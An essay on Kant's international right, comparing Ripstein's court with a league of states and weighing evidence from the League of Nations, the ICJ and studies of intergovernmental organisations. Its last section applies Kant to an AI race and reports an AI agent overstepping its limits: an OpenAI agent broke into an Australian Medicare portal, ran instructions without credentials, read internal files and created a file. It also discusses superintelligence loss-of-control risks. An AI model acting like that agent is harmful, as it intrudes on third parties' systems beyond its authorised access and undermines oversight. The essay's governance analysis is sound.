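Kant's texts give this comparison mixed support. In his second preliminary article he denies that a state is a belonging "like the ground on which it has its seat" (8:344), which suggests that the ground is a belonging. In §61 he says that states hold only provisionally whatever external things they acquire or keep by war, so he seems to think that states can acquire such things. Ripstein could reply that these holdings are provisional only because no judge has ruled on them. He could also cite 6:323–324, where Kant says that the sovereign's ownership of the land is only an idea representing the union of all the citizens' private holdings, and that the sovereign may have no estates of its own.

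The comparison also works better for land that a state has long governed than for land it has just claimed. In 1831 a volcanic island rose out of the sea off Sicily. Britain, France and the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies all claimed it, and it sank again within months. If one of these claims had been valid, every other state would have acquired a duty to stay off an island that anyone could have landed on the week before. The case resembles Anna's fence, and by Ripstein's own argument about fences, such a claim needs a legislature to make it binding. States could make a treaty about new islands, but it would bind only the states that signed it.

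A further difficulty comes from the people who live in the territory. Even if the village is part of a kingdom's body, the farmer there owns his field as Anna owns hers. A court that assigns the village to Northland also decides whose law governs his title, which is a large part of what he needs. But if Southland ignores the ruling and occupies the village, the farmer loses the protection of the law under which he holds the field. If a kingdom is like a body, then Southland has wronged Northland, but the farmer is no more secure.

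### Treaties, and how wars end

If territory is not quite the same as property, then treaties also differ somewhat from contracts. *Political Independence, Territorial Integrity and Private Law Analogies* (Ripstein, 2019) discusses both differences. Anna may sell her goats for any reason she likes, but a king who holds his office for public purposes may not trade away a province that freely. Kant objects to princes who hired out their troops to fight someone else's enemy (8:344).

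Peace treaties are a harder problem because the loser of a war often signs while the winner's army is in his capital. A contract that Ben signs with a knife at his throat doesn't bind him, but if force likewise invalidated peace treaties, very few wars could legally end. In §58 Kant says that the victor relies on his army to dictate terms and drops the question of who wronged whom, and that the concept of a peace treaty includes an amnesty. So the treaty can settle who will hold the village from now on, and the loser has to keep to it, even though nobody has decided who had a right to the village.

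Such a treaty can't replace a court, because force has decided the dispute. In a University of Toronto Faculty of Law article (2021), Ripstein calls deciding disputes by force the "distinctive immorality" of war and says war needs its own morality to address it. According to the faculty's page on his book *Kant and the Law of War*, he bases his standards for starting, fighting and ending wars on the wrong of entering or remaining in a condition where force decides everything. He gives international institutions the task of bringing force under law. The review article *International criminal law as cosmopolitan right in reverse* (2024) recommends reading the book, despite its title, as a comprehensive account of rightful international order.

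Ripstein discusses the United Nations as an example of such institutions, and by this standard it counts as partial progress. Its Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, which is close to the rule Ripstein finds in Kant. The Charter also set up the International Court of Justice, which can decide border disputes, but only between states that accept its jurisdiction.

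One can say much the same of customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as binding. Custom gives a court with no legislature above it some of the law it needs. But custom forms slowly and is often vague, and powerful states influence it more than weak ones do. On a new question, such as who may mine a stretch of deep seabed, the judges might find no settled custom and have to make the law themselves.

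### The league as the final goal

Capps and Rivers (2011), in *Kant's Concept of International Law*, also think that Kant wanted law between states without a world government. They place him between Grotius, who defended just war theory, and writers who wanted a global state. On their account, his goal was a loose confederation of republics that had no power to coerce its members. International law can take this form only as states become republics, so a people that wants a law of nations should begin by getting its own constitution right.

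They disagree with Ripstein about why Kant didn't argue for a world legislature or executive. As they understand him, Ripstein thinks Kant's argument about states is incomplete because of an oversight. They think Kant considered these bodies unnecessary. They note that Ripstein himself goes on to give what looks like an argument that these bodies are unnecessary, so the dispute is mostly about whether Kant overlooked the question.

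Capps and Rivers also think that Kant's objections to a global state are moral and not merely practical, because they rest on obligations that every republic must accept. But they concede that Kant may not be able to rule out the logical possibility that all human beings might unite and replace every existing legal order with a single one. If people could do this rightfully, the confederation would be the right arrangement only as long as they preferred to remain in separate states.

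In both 1784 and 1797 Kant compared his union of states to the Amphictyonic League, an association of ancient Greek tribes around a common shrine. According to the Athenian orator Aeschines, whom Capps and Rivers quote, each of the twelve tribes had two votes on the council, regardless of its size or power. The members swore not to destroy one another's cities or cut off their running water, even in war, and to march against any member that did. The league could therefore punish a member without an army of its own.

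This arrangement is dangerous because the member with the best army may gain most from enforcing the league's judgments. In 346 BC Philip of Macedon defeated the Phocians, whom the league had condemned for seizing the shrine at Delphi, and the council transferred their two votes to him.

Mikalsen offers a different reason for denying the league an army. In §54 Kant says that members must be free to leave so that they can stay out of a war among the others. A league that could enforce its rulings would have to send the citizens of some states to fight other states. Mikalsen grants that a state may ask its people to risk their lives when its own survival is at stake. But he argues that making a Northland baker fight over a valley two thousand miles away uses the baker as a mere means.

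This is a good argument against conscripting people for the league, and it fits Kant's rule that citizens must consent to each war. It is less persuasive against a small force of volunteers, or against fines and trade sanctions. Within a state, police officers risk their lives to enforce judgments in other people's disputes, and few of us think the state treats them as mere means.

### Kant's earlier text, and imperfect states

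One of the two objections to Ripstein's reading in *Ripstein and International Right* is that he doesn't discuss Kant's call in 1793 for public laws backed by power (8:312). Ripstein could answer that Kant had changed his mind by 1795. This seems right about the 1793 passage, but it doesn't help with 8:357, where Kant makes much the same demand. Mikalsen admits that 8:357 gives some support to those who want a state of states. He relies instead on 8:356, where Kant says that reason necessarily connects the league with the concept of international right, and on 8:385. The texts are therefore divided on this point, and a defender of the court has to treat 8:357 as the exception.

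The other objection is that every existing state is at least partly despotic. Perfect republics might never attack one another, but real governments do, and their neighbours have reason to fear them. According to the post, Kant also never explicitly argues that states can act only for public purposes.

As the post describes it, *Force and Freedom* doesn't answer this objection, but we can guess part of Ripstein's answer from what he says about individuals. He thinks their duty to leave the state of nature doesn't depend on how dangerous people are, so he could say that dangerous neighbours give a state reason to build defences but not to form a world government.

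This deals with fear but not the whole objection, because one of Ripstein's two grounds for treating states differently from persons was that states are public. Suppose Southland's king runs the country as his private estate and goes to war to get more silver. He acts for a private purpose, as Ben may, and Northland faces something much more like a private will. Capps and Rivers avoid part of the difficulty by saying that the confederation becomes possible only as its members become republics. That leaves open what should happen until then, when most disputes that lead to war may involve at least one state that isn't a republic.

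### Varden's case for a public authority

Varden shares much of Ripstein's view of individuals but draws a more demanding conclusion about states. In *International and Cosmopolitan Political Obligations*, Varden argues that states need an international public authority to give them assurance as well as to settle their borders, and would need it even if none of them were aggressive.

Suppose a superpower, Eastland, offers to guarantee the peace between Northland and Southland. Eastland has interests of its own, so both kingdoms would depend on its choices. It also couldn't guarantee its own good behaviour towards them. They would need a still stronger state to do that, whose behaviour would also need a guarantee, and so on without end. Varden concludes that only a body that represents every state, and no state in particular, can give them assurance. An agreement that either kingdom could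 abandon wouldn't be enough. She therefore holds that no state has a right to refuse to establish such an authority.

Ripstein's actual view, that states don't have an assurance problem, would block the first part of this argument if the comparison with a body holds. But the comparison is much less helpful for what Kant calls cosmopolitan right, the law that governs relations between states and foreigners, which Varden also discusses. Suppose a merchant in Northland sells grain to a miller in Southland and they disagree about its quality. Their dispute is about a contract, which people acquire, unlike their bodies. If they hire an arbitrator, they can then disagree about whether he has done his job properly. Varden thinks they need a public judge whose authority doesn't come from their own agreement.

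Varden applies the same reasoning to companies that operate in oppressive countries, where no legitimate court has authority over the company and its workers. In her view, just states may not let their companies work there unless the states set up a common legal framework to regulate them. People without a state are in a worse position. Kant says that a country may not turn a visitor away if this would destroy him (8:358), but Varden points out that once he is inside, he lives under laws he had no share in making.

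A defender of Ripstein would probably answer that national courts could hear most of these cases, under treaties that assign each case to a court. This would probably be enough for the merchant and the miller, since each has a state to negotiate for him. It would do much less for the worker under an oppressive government, and it fails for the stateless person, because no government signs treaties on his behalf. Ripstein's court for disputes between states therefore seems too narrow to make all relations across borders rightful, even if he is right about territory.

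It is hard to say how far Varden's authority differs from Ripstein's court, because she explicitly leaves its structure open. She opposes imposing it by force now. Reckless attempts to create it could add to the lawlessness, so she recommends voluntary steps, such as regional bodies like the European Union, and reads Kant's praise of free association as advice about prudence. Mikalsen reports that in another paper of 2008 she denies that the authority could ever have a permanent monopoly on coercion, yet gives it a republican constitution with three branches. He can't see how both could be true, since a body with no coercive power has no executive. The two claims might be consistent if the authority had a limited force of its own and states kept theirs, but it would then be more than a court.

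### A judgment that nobody enforces

If the court rules for Northland, Southland's king can ignore the judgment. Höffe's objection to the league, that it can't enforce its decisions, therefore applies to the court too. Alexander Hamilton made a similar complaint about the American confederation, writing in *The Federalist* that a law with no penalty for disobedience is really only advice. Capps and Rivers cite *The Federalist* in their discussion of confederations.

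Mikalsen replies, in an argument that is his own and not Ripstein's, that before there was a court, even the most conscientious king could only impose his own judgment on the other kingdom or submit to its judgment. With a court, he can accept a ruling that comes from neither side. A king who ignores the ruling does wrong, but he could have followed it, so the court has made rightful relations possible even though it can't guarantee them.

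That is a real improvement, but a court for Anna and Ben without a bailiff would be one too. Ben could obey it, yet Kant still thinks they would need an executive. Mikalsen's reply therefore works only if states don't need assurance. Like Ripstein's reading, it depends on the comparison between territory and a body.

Ripstein would probably add that a ruling changes which uses of force count as defense. While the border was uncertain, both kingdoms could claim in good faith to be defending the village, but once the court has ruled for Northland, only Northland can. If Southland's troops stay, they are aggressors. Northland may then drive them out, and other states may help without having to guess who is right.

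This answer is good enough for a strong state or one with loyal allies. A weak Northland would win the judgment but still not have the village, and if Mikalsen is right about neutrality, no other state would have a duty to help it. Whether the ruling took effect would then depend on the size of Southland's army, which is very close to what Ripstein finds immoral about war.

The comparison with a body doesn't remove this problem either. Anna's right not to be hit doesn't depend on any guarantee, yet we wouldn't think her state had done enough if its courts convicted her attackers but left her to stop them herself. Ripstein might say that a state already has an executive for the sake of property and can use it to protect bodies too. But on his own account of the state, as the University of Toronto Faculty of Law describes it, public law governs every use of force. With a court but no executive,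 law would govern the judgment between the two kingdoms, but the force that carries it out would still belong to the kingdoms.

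## Can a league without powers of enforcement keep the peace?

Friedrich Gentz, a Prussian official, thought a league without powers of enforcement would add nothing to the peace states were already willing to keep. Stafford (2015), in *The Alternative to Perpetual Peace*, counts him among Kant's most influential students. In an essay of 1800, Gentz argued that states honour a voluntary treaty only as long as no signatory has "both the will and the power to break it", in Kleingeld's translation. As long as that holds, he said, they would be at peace without the treaty. On this view, if Southland wants the disputed village and has the army to take it, its king will ignore the league or leave it. If he doesn't want the village, or can't take it, Northland would be safe without the league.

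According to Tochigi (2013), who translated Gentz's essay into Japanese, Gentz rejected a universal state, Fichte's scheme for a state closed to foreign trade, and two kinds of federation. He fell back on the balance of power, which Kant had ridiculed. The balance limits states' power to break the peace, which is the second half of Gentz's formula. A league without an army can hardly do the same, so to achieve anything it has to change what governments want to do.

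Gentz's argument against a league without powers of enforcement depends on treating each government's will as fixed before it joins. Otherwise, it doesn't follow that the same peace would exist without the treaty. The assumption is plausible for a king who wants silver mines, but less so for two governments that each sincerely believe the village is theirs. Northland's ministers may be ready to fight because they have never seen Southland's evidence, or because they can't back down in front of their own generals without an excuse. A hearing could show them the evidence, and an arbitrator's ruling could give them the excuse.

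In her reply to Gentz, Kleingeld admits that Kant says remarkably little about how the league would work, but she finds an outline in the congress of §61, where ministers submit their complaints to arbitration. Without such a body, governments have to arrange talks afresh in each crisis, and they may not look for an impartial mediator before they start fighting. Kant observes at 8:368 that other states will often offer to mediate, because a war would hurt them too. Kleingeld thinks this shows how useful a permanent league would be, although one could also take it to mean that no league is needed.

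She doesn't expect the league to succeed every time, and neither did Kant. She argues that sceptics count the wars that leagues failed to stop but forget the disputes that mediation settled and the wars it shortened. She says it is an empirical question whether voluntary institutions prevent, delay or limit enough fighting to give states time to reform themselves. That question is hard to answer because it requires knowing which wars would have happened without a league.

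### The League of Nations

The best evidence for Gentz's view is the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1920, more than a century after he wrote. Its members promised that if a dispute might lead to war, they would submit it to arbitration, a court or the League's Council, and then wait three months after the outcome before fighting. If a member went to war in breach of these promises, the others had to cut off trade and finance with it. The Council could recommend military action but had no troops of its own, and any member could leave on two years' notice.

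In September 1931, Japanese officers blew up a stretch of railway in Manchuria and blamed the Chinese, which gave their army a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the League, whose commission of inquiry took about a year to report. The League's Assembly accepted the commission's findings in February 1933, with only Japan voting against them. The following month Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League, and it kept Manchuria. Germany left later that year. In October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia, another member, and most of the League imposed sanctions. But they didn't cut off Italy's oil, and Britain let Italian troopships through the Suez Canal. Italy had conquered Ethiopia by May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions that summer.

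Japan and Italy had the will and the power to break their promises, and the League didn't stop them, which is what Gentz predicted. But the Italian case is also awkward for people who think the solution is to give a league powers of enforcement. On paper, the League of Nations had more such powers than Kant's league, but its members weren't willing to use them. Britain and France still hoped for Italy's help against Germany, and they didn't want to risk a war with it over Ethiopia.

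Another difference Kleingeld notes is that members of the League of Nations kept their standing armies, which Kant wanted abolished. Kant also wanted the league to form around a powerful republic, whereas the three states that did most to wreck the League were a military-dominated empire and two dictatorships. These differences matter, but they are a risky defence of his proposal, because a league that keeps the peace only among disarmed and peaceable republics comes close to what Gentz complained about.

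The League had successes too, mostly against weaker states. In October 1925, Greek troops marched into Bulgaria after a border shooting. The Council told both sides to stop fighting and withdraw. Greece did so and later paid compensation. In 1933, Colombia and Peru, which had been fighting over the Amazon town of Leticia, let a League commission govern it for a year while they negotiated. Peru then gave up the town.

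Gentz could say that Greece gave way because it lacked the power to defy Britain and France, which happened to agree with each other. That is probably true, but it doesn't support his conclusion that peace would have existed anyway. Greece was strong enough to beat Bulgaria, which the 1919 peace treaty had largely disarmed, and the invasion had already begun. Without a Council in session, somebody would have had to organise the great powers' pressure from scratch while the Greek army advanced.

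### A river border in court

Botswana and Namibia had a dispute much like the one between Northland and Southland. An 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany, which then ruled the area, put the border in the main channel of the Chobe River. At one point the river divides around an island, and the two countries disagreed about which channel was the main one. The island belonged to Botswana, which had posted soldiers there, if the main channel was the northern one, and to Namibia if it was the southern one.

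The president of Zimbabwe mediated, and the two governments appointed a joint team of experts, who couldn't agree. In 1996 the governments asked the International Court of Justice to decide. The judges compared the depth and width of the channels and the flow of water through them, and in December 1999 they ruled by eleven votes to four that the northern channel was the main one. Namibia accepted the judgment, although the Court could not force it to.

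Nobody can show that the two countries would otherwise have fought. The island is only about three and a half square kilometres, much of it under water for part of the year, and the governments were on fairly good terms. Still, the case is a clear example of what Kant wanted from his congress, because two states sincerely disagreed about what a treaty meant and a judge settled the matter without a war.

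The dispute between Chad and Libya over the Aouzou Strip is a harder test, because the two countries had already fought over it. Libya still held the territory when the Court awarded all of it to Chad in February 1994, but had withdrawn by the end of May, with United Nations observers watching. Libya's army was much better equipped than Chad's, but it had suffered a humiliating defeat in 1987, so Libya's government doesn't quite fit Gentz's example of a king with both the will and the power either.

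These two cases are not unusual. In a 2004 book on compliance with the Court's decisions, Constanze Schulte found that states had carried out most of its final judgments, though some were slow to do so. (Nigeria took almost four years to withdraw its troops from the Bakassi peninsula, which the Court had awarded to Cameroon in 2002.) Open defiance was rare, but Iceland ignored a judgment on fishing limits in 1974, Iran refused to release American hostages in 1980, and the United States rejected a 1986 ruling that it had broken the law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Nicaragua then took the matter to the Security Council, which may act to enforce the Court's judgments, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

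Iceland, Iran and the United States also all denied that the Court had any right to hear their cases, and none took part in the hearings on the merits. Chad and Libya, like Botswana and Namibia, had agreed to let the judges decide. So the Court's good record may be due less to the Court than to the governments that use it, since a government that can't bear to lose a dispute will usually keep it out of court if it can.

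### Counting disputes

Since both sides can pick their cases, political scientists have looked for patterns across many pairs of states. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) summarise the results of their book of the same year, which covers 1885 to 1992. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether there was a militarised dispute, in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against the other. They estimated how the chance of a dispute varied with three factors they trace to Kant: democracy, trade, and the number of intergovernmental organisations both states belonged to. They allowed for the distance between the states, whether they shared a border, whether they were allies, the balance of power between them, and whether one was a major power.

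Pairs with a dense network of shared memberships had a 24 per cent lower annual chance of a dispute than a typical pair. If a typical pair had a chance of four in a hundred, for example, such a pair would have a chance of about three in a hundred. The figures for democracy and trade were larger, at 33 and 43 per cent, and when all three were high together the chance fell by 71 per cent. (Trade is a loose stand-in for Kant's third definitive article, which is about how a country must treat foreign visitors.)

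The result for organisations is the least reliable of the three. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam ran twelve tests of the same ideas in 2000. Democracy was associated with peace in all twelve and trade in nine, but shared membership had no statistically significant effect in any of them. Oneal and Russett attribute this partly to the choice of cases, because Bennett and Stam included every pair of states, and most pairs, like Bolivia and Nepal, have almost no occasion to fight. The effect is clearer among politically relevant pairs, such as neighbours. This is a reasonable answer, but a finding that depends on the sample deserves less confidence. Later studies disagree. Some find that states with more shared memberships have fewer disputes, some find that they have more, and some find no difference.

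A simple count gives a fisheries commission the same weight as a security pact, which may be one reason for the confusion. Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom (2004), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?*, therefore sorted organisations by how developed their institutions were. Some do little more than hold meetings and collect information. Others can mediate, arbitrate or put pressure on members, for instance by withholding loans. Mainly the more developed organisations were associated with fewer disputes.

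This supports the case for Kant's congress only if arbitration itself keeps the peace, because his congress could arbitrate disputes but couldn't withhold anything from anyone. Boehmer and colleagues put bodies that arbitrate in the same class as bodies that can apply pressure, so we can't tell from their results which of the two activities keeps the peace.

Shannon, Morey and Boehmke (2010), in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, come closer to an answer. They used disputes between 1950 and 2000 to test the other half of Kleingeld's claim, that a league can shorten conflicts it fails to prevent. If organisations settle the easy quarrels early, the disputes that do break out among their members will be unusually hard to resolve, and a simple comparison will make membership look less useful than it is. Shannon and colleagues allowed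 for this and found that disputes were shorter between states that belonged to more of the same organisations.

They also distinguished two ways an organisation might help. Each side in a dispute may misjudge how strong or determined the other is, and an organisation can supply better information. Or both sides may judge this roughly correctly but not trust each other to keep a settlement, and an organisation can give them more to lose by breaking it. Organisations that could do this shortened disputes. Those that could only improve information had no effect on their length.

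That is a problem for the part of Kleingeld's reply that relies on opening channels of communication. Two kingdoms already at war have learned a good deal about each other's armies, so it may be too late for information to help, though a hearing beforehand might have prevented the war. But Kant thought the trouble with most peace treaties was that neither side could count on the other to keep them, and a league that any member may leave does little to solve that problem.

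### Would they have kept the peace anyway?

A statistical version of Gentz's objection applies to all of these figures. States choose which organisations to join, and they may join the ones whose rules they would have followed anyway. Suppose that a hundred pairs of friendly states join a league and have one armed dispute a year among them, while a hundred hostile pairs stay out and have five. The members would have 80 per cent fewer disputes than the non-members even if the league had no effect.

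Selection can also make a league look less effective than it is. Governments that expect trouble with a neighbour may join an organisation to manage it, and the United Nations deliberately admits states that are enemies of each other. Such an organisation will have many disputes among its members however much good it does.

Oneal and Russett accept that peace may lead to shared membership as well as the reverse, so they look at the order of events. If two states' past memberships help to predict whether they will have a dispute this year, even after accounting for their past disputes, then membership probably does more than reflect existing good relations. They applied this test to nearly 10,000 pairs of states and concluded that shared membership does make disputes less likely, though they focused mostly on trade. The test can't exclude every alternative. If two governments join organisations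 together because they expect decades of good relations, and then stay at peace, their membership will predict peace even though the organisations contributed nothing to it.

A debate about currency rules shows another way to approach the problem. Members of the International Monetary Fund may promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade, and those that make the promise do restrict payments less. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that this was mostly because the governments that promised were the ones already likely to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that her method relied on strong assumptions. They compared governments that had made the promise with similar ones that hadn't, and found that governments likely to comply were more likely to promise, but that the promise also constrained them.

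So Gentz seems to be wrong that a voluntary treaty never adds anything. It is less clear how far this helps the league. A government that breaks a promise about payments may frighten off investors, and it gives up fairly little by keeping one. But Southland's king might have to give up a village that he believes is his.

### What enforcement adds

The broadest review of the evidence is discouraging. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. The studies covered 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, on trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea, and security. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently did what they were meant to do. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told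 Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*, 2022) that they had found no significant intended effect for security treaties.

The researchers also examined whether procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency or enforcement made treaties more effective. Global Strategy Lab's *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research* (2022) reports that only enforcement was associated with better results. Kant's congress offers little beyond complaints and arbitration, so this finding looks like strong support for Gentz.

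The evidence that treaties work better with enforcement is a weaker objection to a league without it than it looks. Hoffman and colleagues examined whether treaties achieved their own aims, such as less torture or cleaner air, and a procedure that fails to stop a government from torturing prisoners might still stop two governments from fighting over a border. Governments may also accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case treaties with enforcement would do better even if nobody ever enforced them. They also found that the treaties that worked did so more by changing norms and expectations than through slow legal processes. That fits Kant's hope that governments which deal with one another under common rules will come to accept the principles behind them.

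Enforcement is also possible without a world government. If a member of the World Trade Organization loses a case and doesn't comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs against it. The organisation has no police, so its members enforce the rulings themselves. A league for peace could similarly require its members to cut off trade with a state that ignored an arbitrator. Such a league would be stronger than the one Kant describes and much weaker than a state of states. But this kind of enforcement favours the strong, as it did in the League of Nations. A large country's tariffs hurt a small country badly, and the large country may hardly notice any imposed in return.

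### Fewer wars, or rightful peace?

Kant claimed only that a league could hold back war. If the lower estimates are right, and a dense web of organisations prevents even a tenth of armed disputes, he had good reason to recommend a league. The evidence makes it likely that such bodies do some good, especially where the parties disagree sincerely and could bear to lose. It is much less reassuring about powerful states that want something badly. Wars between great powers are the ones people most need a league to prevent, but they are so rare that we can learn very little about them from averages over thousands of pairs of states.

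Kleingeld's reading depends most on whether the years of peace that a league gains lead its members to reform themselves and eventually to want a federation, and none of these researchers measured that. Their data also don't distinguish a rightful peace from any other kind. When Namibia gave up its claim because a court had ruled against it, the year counted as one without a militarised dispute. It would have counted the same way if Namibia had given up the claim because Botswana had more soldiers, though for Kant the two countries would still have been letting force decide.

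## Is an unregulated AI race a lawless condition that states must leave?

An AI race is a competition between states, and between firms under their jurisdiction, to build the most capable AI first, with no common binding rule on pace or safety. The United States and China are the main competitors. Kant wrote about territory, armies and treaties, and the best-known arguments about an AI race start from national security, so applying his tests to it extends his argument to a case he never considered. The same questions apply as in the case of Northland and Southland: whether the parties can avoid affecting one another, whether one side's growing power threatens the others, whether each acts on its own judgment of its rights, and whether they have a common judge.

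### What the parties can do to one another

Kant's duty holds between parties who can't avoid affecting each other. Borders bring mostly neighbours into contact, but AI can affect distant states too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, considers a state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People everywhere are in danger if the state loses control of it, and if the state keeps control, it may be able to do what it likes to every other state. Closing the border protects nobody from either danger. These forecasts may be wrong, but AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, already affect people abroad. In June 2026 an American company's agent broke into an Australian government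 server.

It is less certain that a lead in AI would threaten other states as a growing army does, which is the kind of threat Kant has in mind in §56. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile shield possible, so that the rival could no longer retaliate. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about this. One contributor, James Fearon, argues that a nuclear power could protect its weapons with decoys, random movements and computers kept off any network, and that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike in the real world. Another, Karl Mueller, points out that governments will act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly expects a rival to disarm it may still attack first, and no one has the authority to correct its estimate.

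Each state also decides for itself how much danger it may impose on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Calculations put the real risk lower, and the test went ahead. A few people in one country had decided how much risk was acceptable for everyone on earth.

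A government in an AI race might accept much more risk. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, an outcome it considers equally disastrous. A state that puts its own survival first will then proceed. Even if its estimates are right, Brazilians would bear the same 10 per cent risk without having any say in the decision.

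### What law binds states on frontier AI?

At the end of 2026, no treaty in force limits how capable an AI a state may build or sets how safe that AI must be. General international law still applies. Under the UN Charter's ban on force, Southland may not bomb a data centre in Northland just because it fears the AI system inside. But the Charter has no rule about whether Northland may build that system. The Security Council could call the project a threat to peace and order Northland to stop, but if the project were American or Chinese, its own government could veto the order. Neither China nor the United States accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes in general.

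Customary rules on state responsibility cover some injuries. A state answers for what its own officials do, and for a private firm's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. It must also not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, as the International Court of Justice held in 1949 after British warships had struck mines off Albania. It is unsettled how these rules apply when an AI does something nobody told it to do. States disagree even about deliberate intrusions by governments. France says that another state's unauthorised entry into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that there is a separate rule to that effect. A state decides for itself, in the first instance, whether another has wronged it, and may then respond with countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation it owes the other.

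The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, helped negotiate it. China was not among them. The treaty requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was still not in force in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and only the European Union had ratified it by then. Until the treaty enters into force, states that have signed it need only avoid acts that would defeat its purpose.

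Even in force, the convention would not cover most of an AI race. Under Article 3, a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. National defence is excluded altogether. Research on systems not yet available for use is also excluded, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that trained a secret model for military use could say that the convention didn't apply. If another party disagreed, the two would have to negotiate or settle the matter by other peaceful means. The convention provides for a conference of the parties to interpret it and monitor how states carry it out, but Portfolio notes that the conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

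National and regional AI laws have more force, but they bind firms and users within a jurisdiction rather than governing relations between states. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, allows heavy fines on companies but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

The Australian break-in shows how little of this law a government can use even against a friendly country. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute and turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance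 scheme. It got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, then read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security staff had documented the break-in by 12 August. The company told Australia on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Australian staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports, and OpenAI apologised.

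In November Albanese announced a regulator for AI safety, with financial penalties and mandatory reporting of such incidents. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* adds that it was unclear whether the break-in had violated any Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* claims that it had not violated any, and that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

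Suppose Australia and the United States disagreed about whether the American government should have prevented the break-in, or owed Australia anything for it. An Australian court could try OpenAI under Australian law, and an American court could do so under American law, but each court belongs to one of the parties. Australia could take the United States to the International Court of Justice only with American consent. It would then have to show that the American government had controlled the agent, or had knowingly let OpenAI use American territory for the break-in, and there is no sign of either.

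Australia's new regulator won't fill this gap. It may make companies more careful, and a state is entitled to protect its own servers, but the regulator will apply Australia's view of what an American company owes Australians. Cyprus Mail notes that Washington had already criticised Australia's rules for technology firms. If the regulator fined OpenAI and the United States responded with tariffs, a trade panel might examine the tariffs, but nobody with authority over both governments would decide who had been right about the agent.

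Australia also depended heavily on OpenAI for the facts, since its own systems had missed the break-in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other sites looked entirely normal. One of them belonged to the health institute, and according to the later account, the agent had tried to get the institute's non-public data. Marles also called the impact of the Medicare incident relatively minor, which seems fair. Staying so calm would have been harder if an agent from a rival's laboratory had entered a weapons plant. The government would then have had little besides the rival's own records to show that no one had ordered an attack.

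### Why trust is not enough

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if the other did, and races only because it fears the other will. People often describe an arms race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose Northland and Southland are deciding whether to restrain their AI projects. The table gives the value of each outcome to Northland, and Southland's values are the same with the roles reversed.

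| | Southland restrains | Southland races |
|---|---|---|
| Northland restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Northland races | 3 | 2 |

Northland's best outcome is mutual restraint, because even winning a race carries dangers. Its worst is to hold back while Southland races. Let *p* be the probability, as Northland sees it, that Southland will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* to Northland on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good if 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, that is, if *p* is at least 2/3. Two kingdoms that both prefer restraint will therefore race anyway if each thinks the other has only an even chance of holding back. (If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make restraint pay.)

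The worse a mutual race is, the less trust the kingdoms need to hold back. If it were worth 1 instead of 2, an even chance that the other would hold back too would be enough. Katzke and Futerman use a wider gap, in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and restraint alone 0. (This is the only reading of their table that fits their text.) With those figures, one chance in nine is enough. They conclude that states don't need to be able to check on one another perfectly, and that the project would be hard to hide because it needs enormous data centres. They also doubt that a treaty would need much enforcement, since fear of the conflict that a race would bring might keep states to it.

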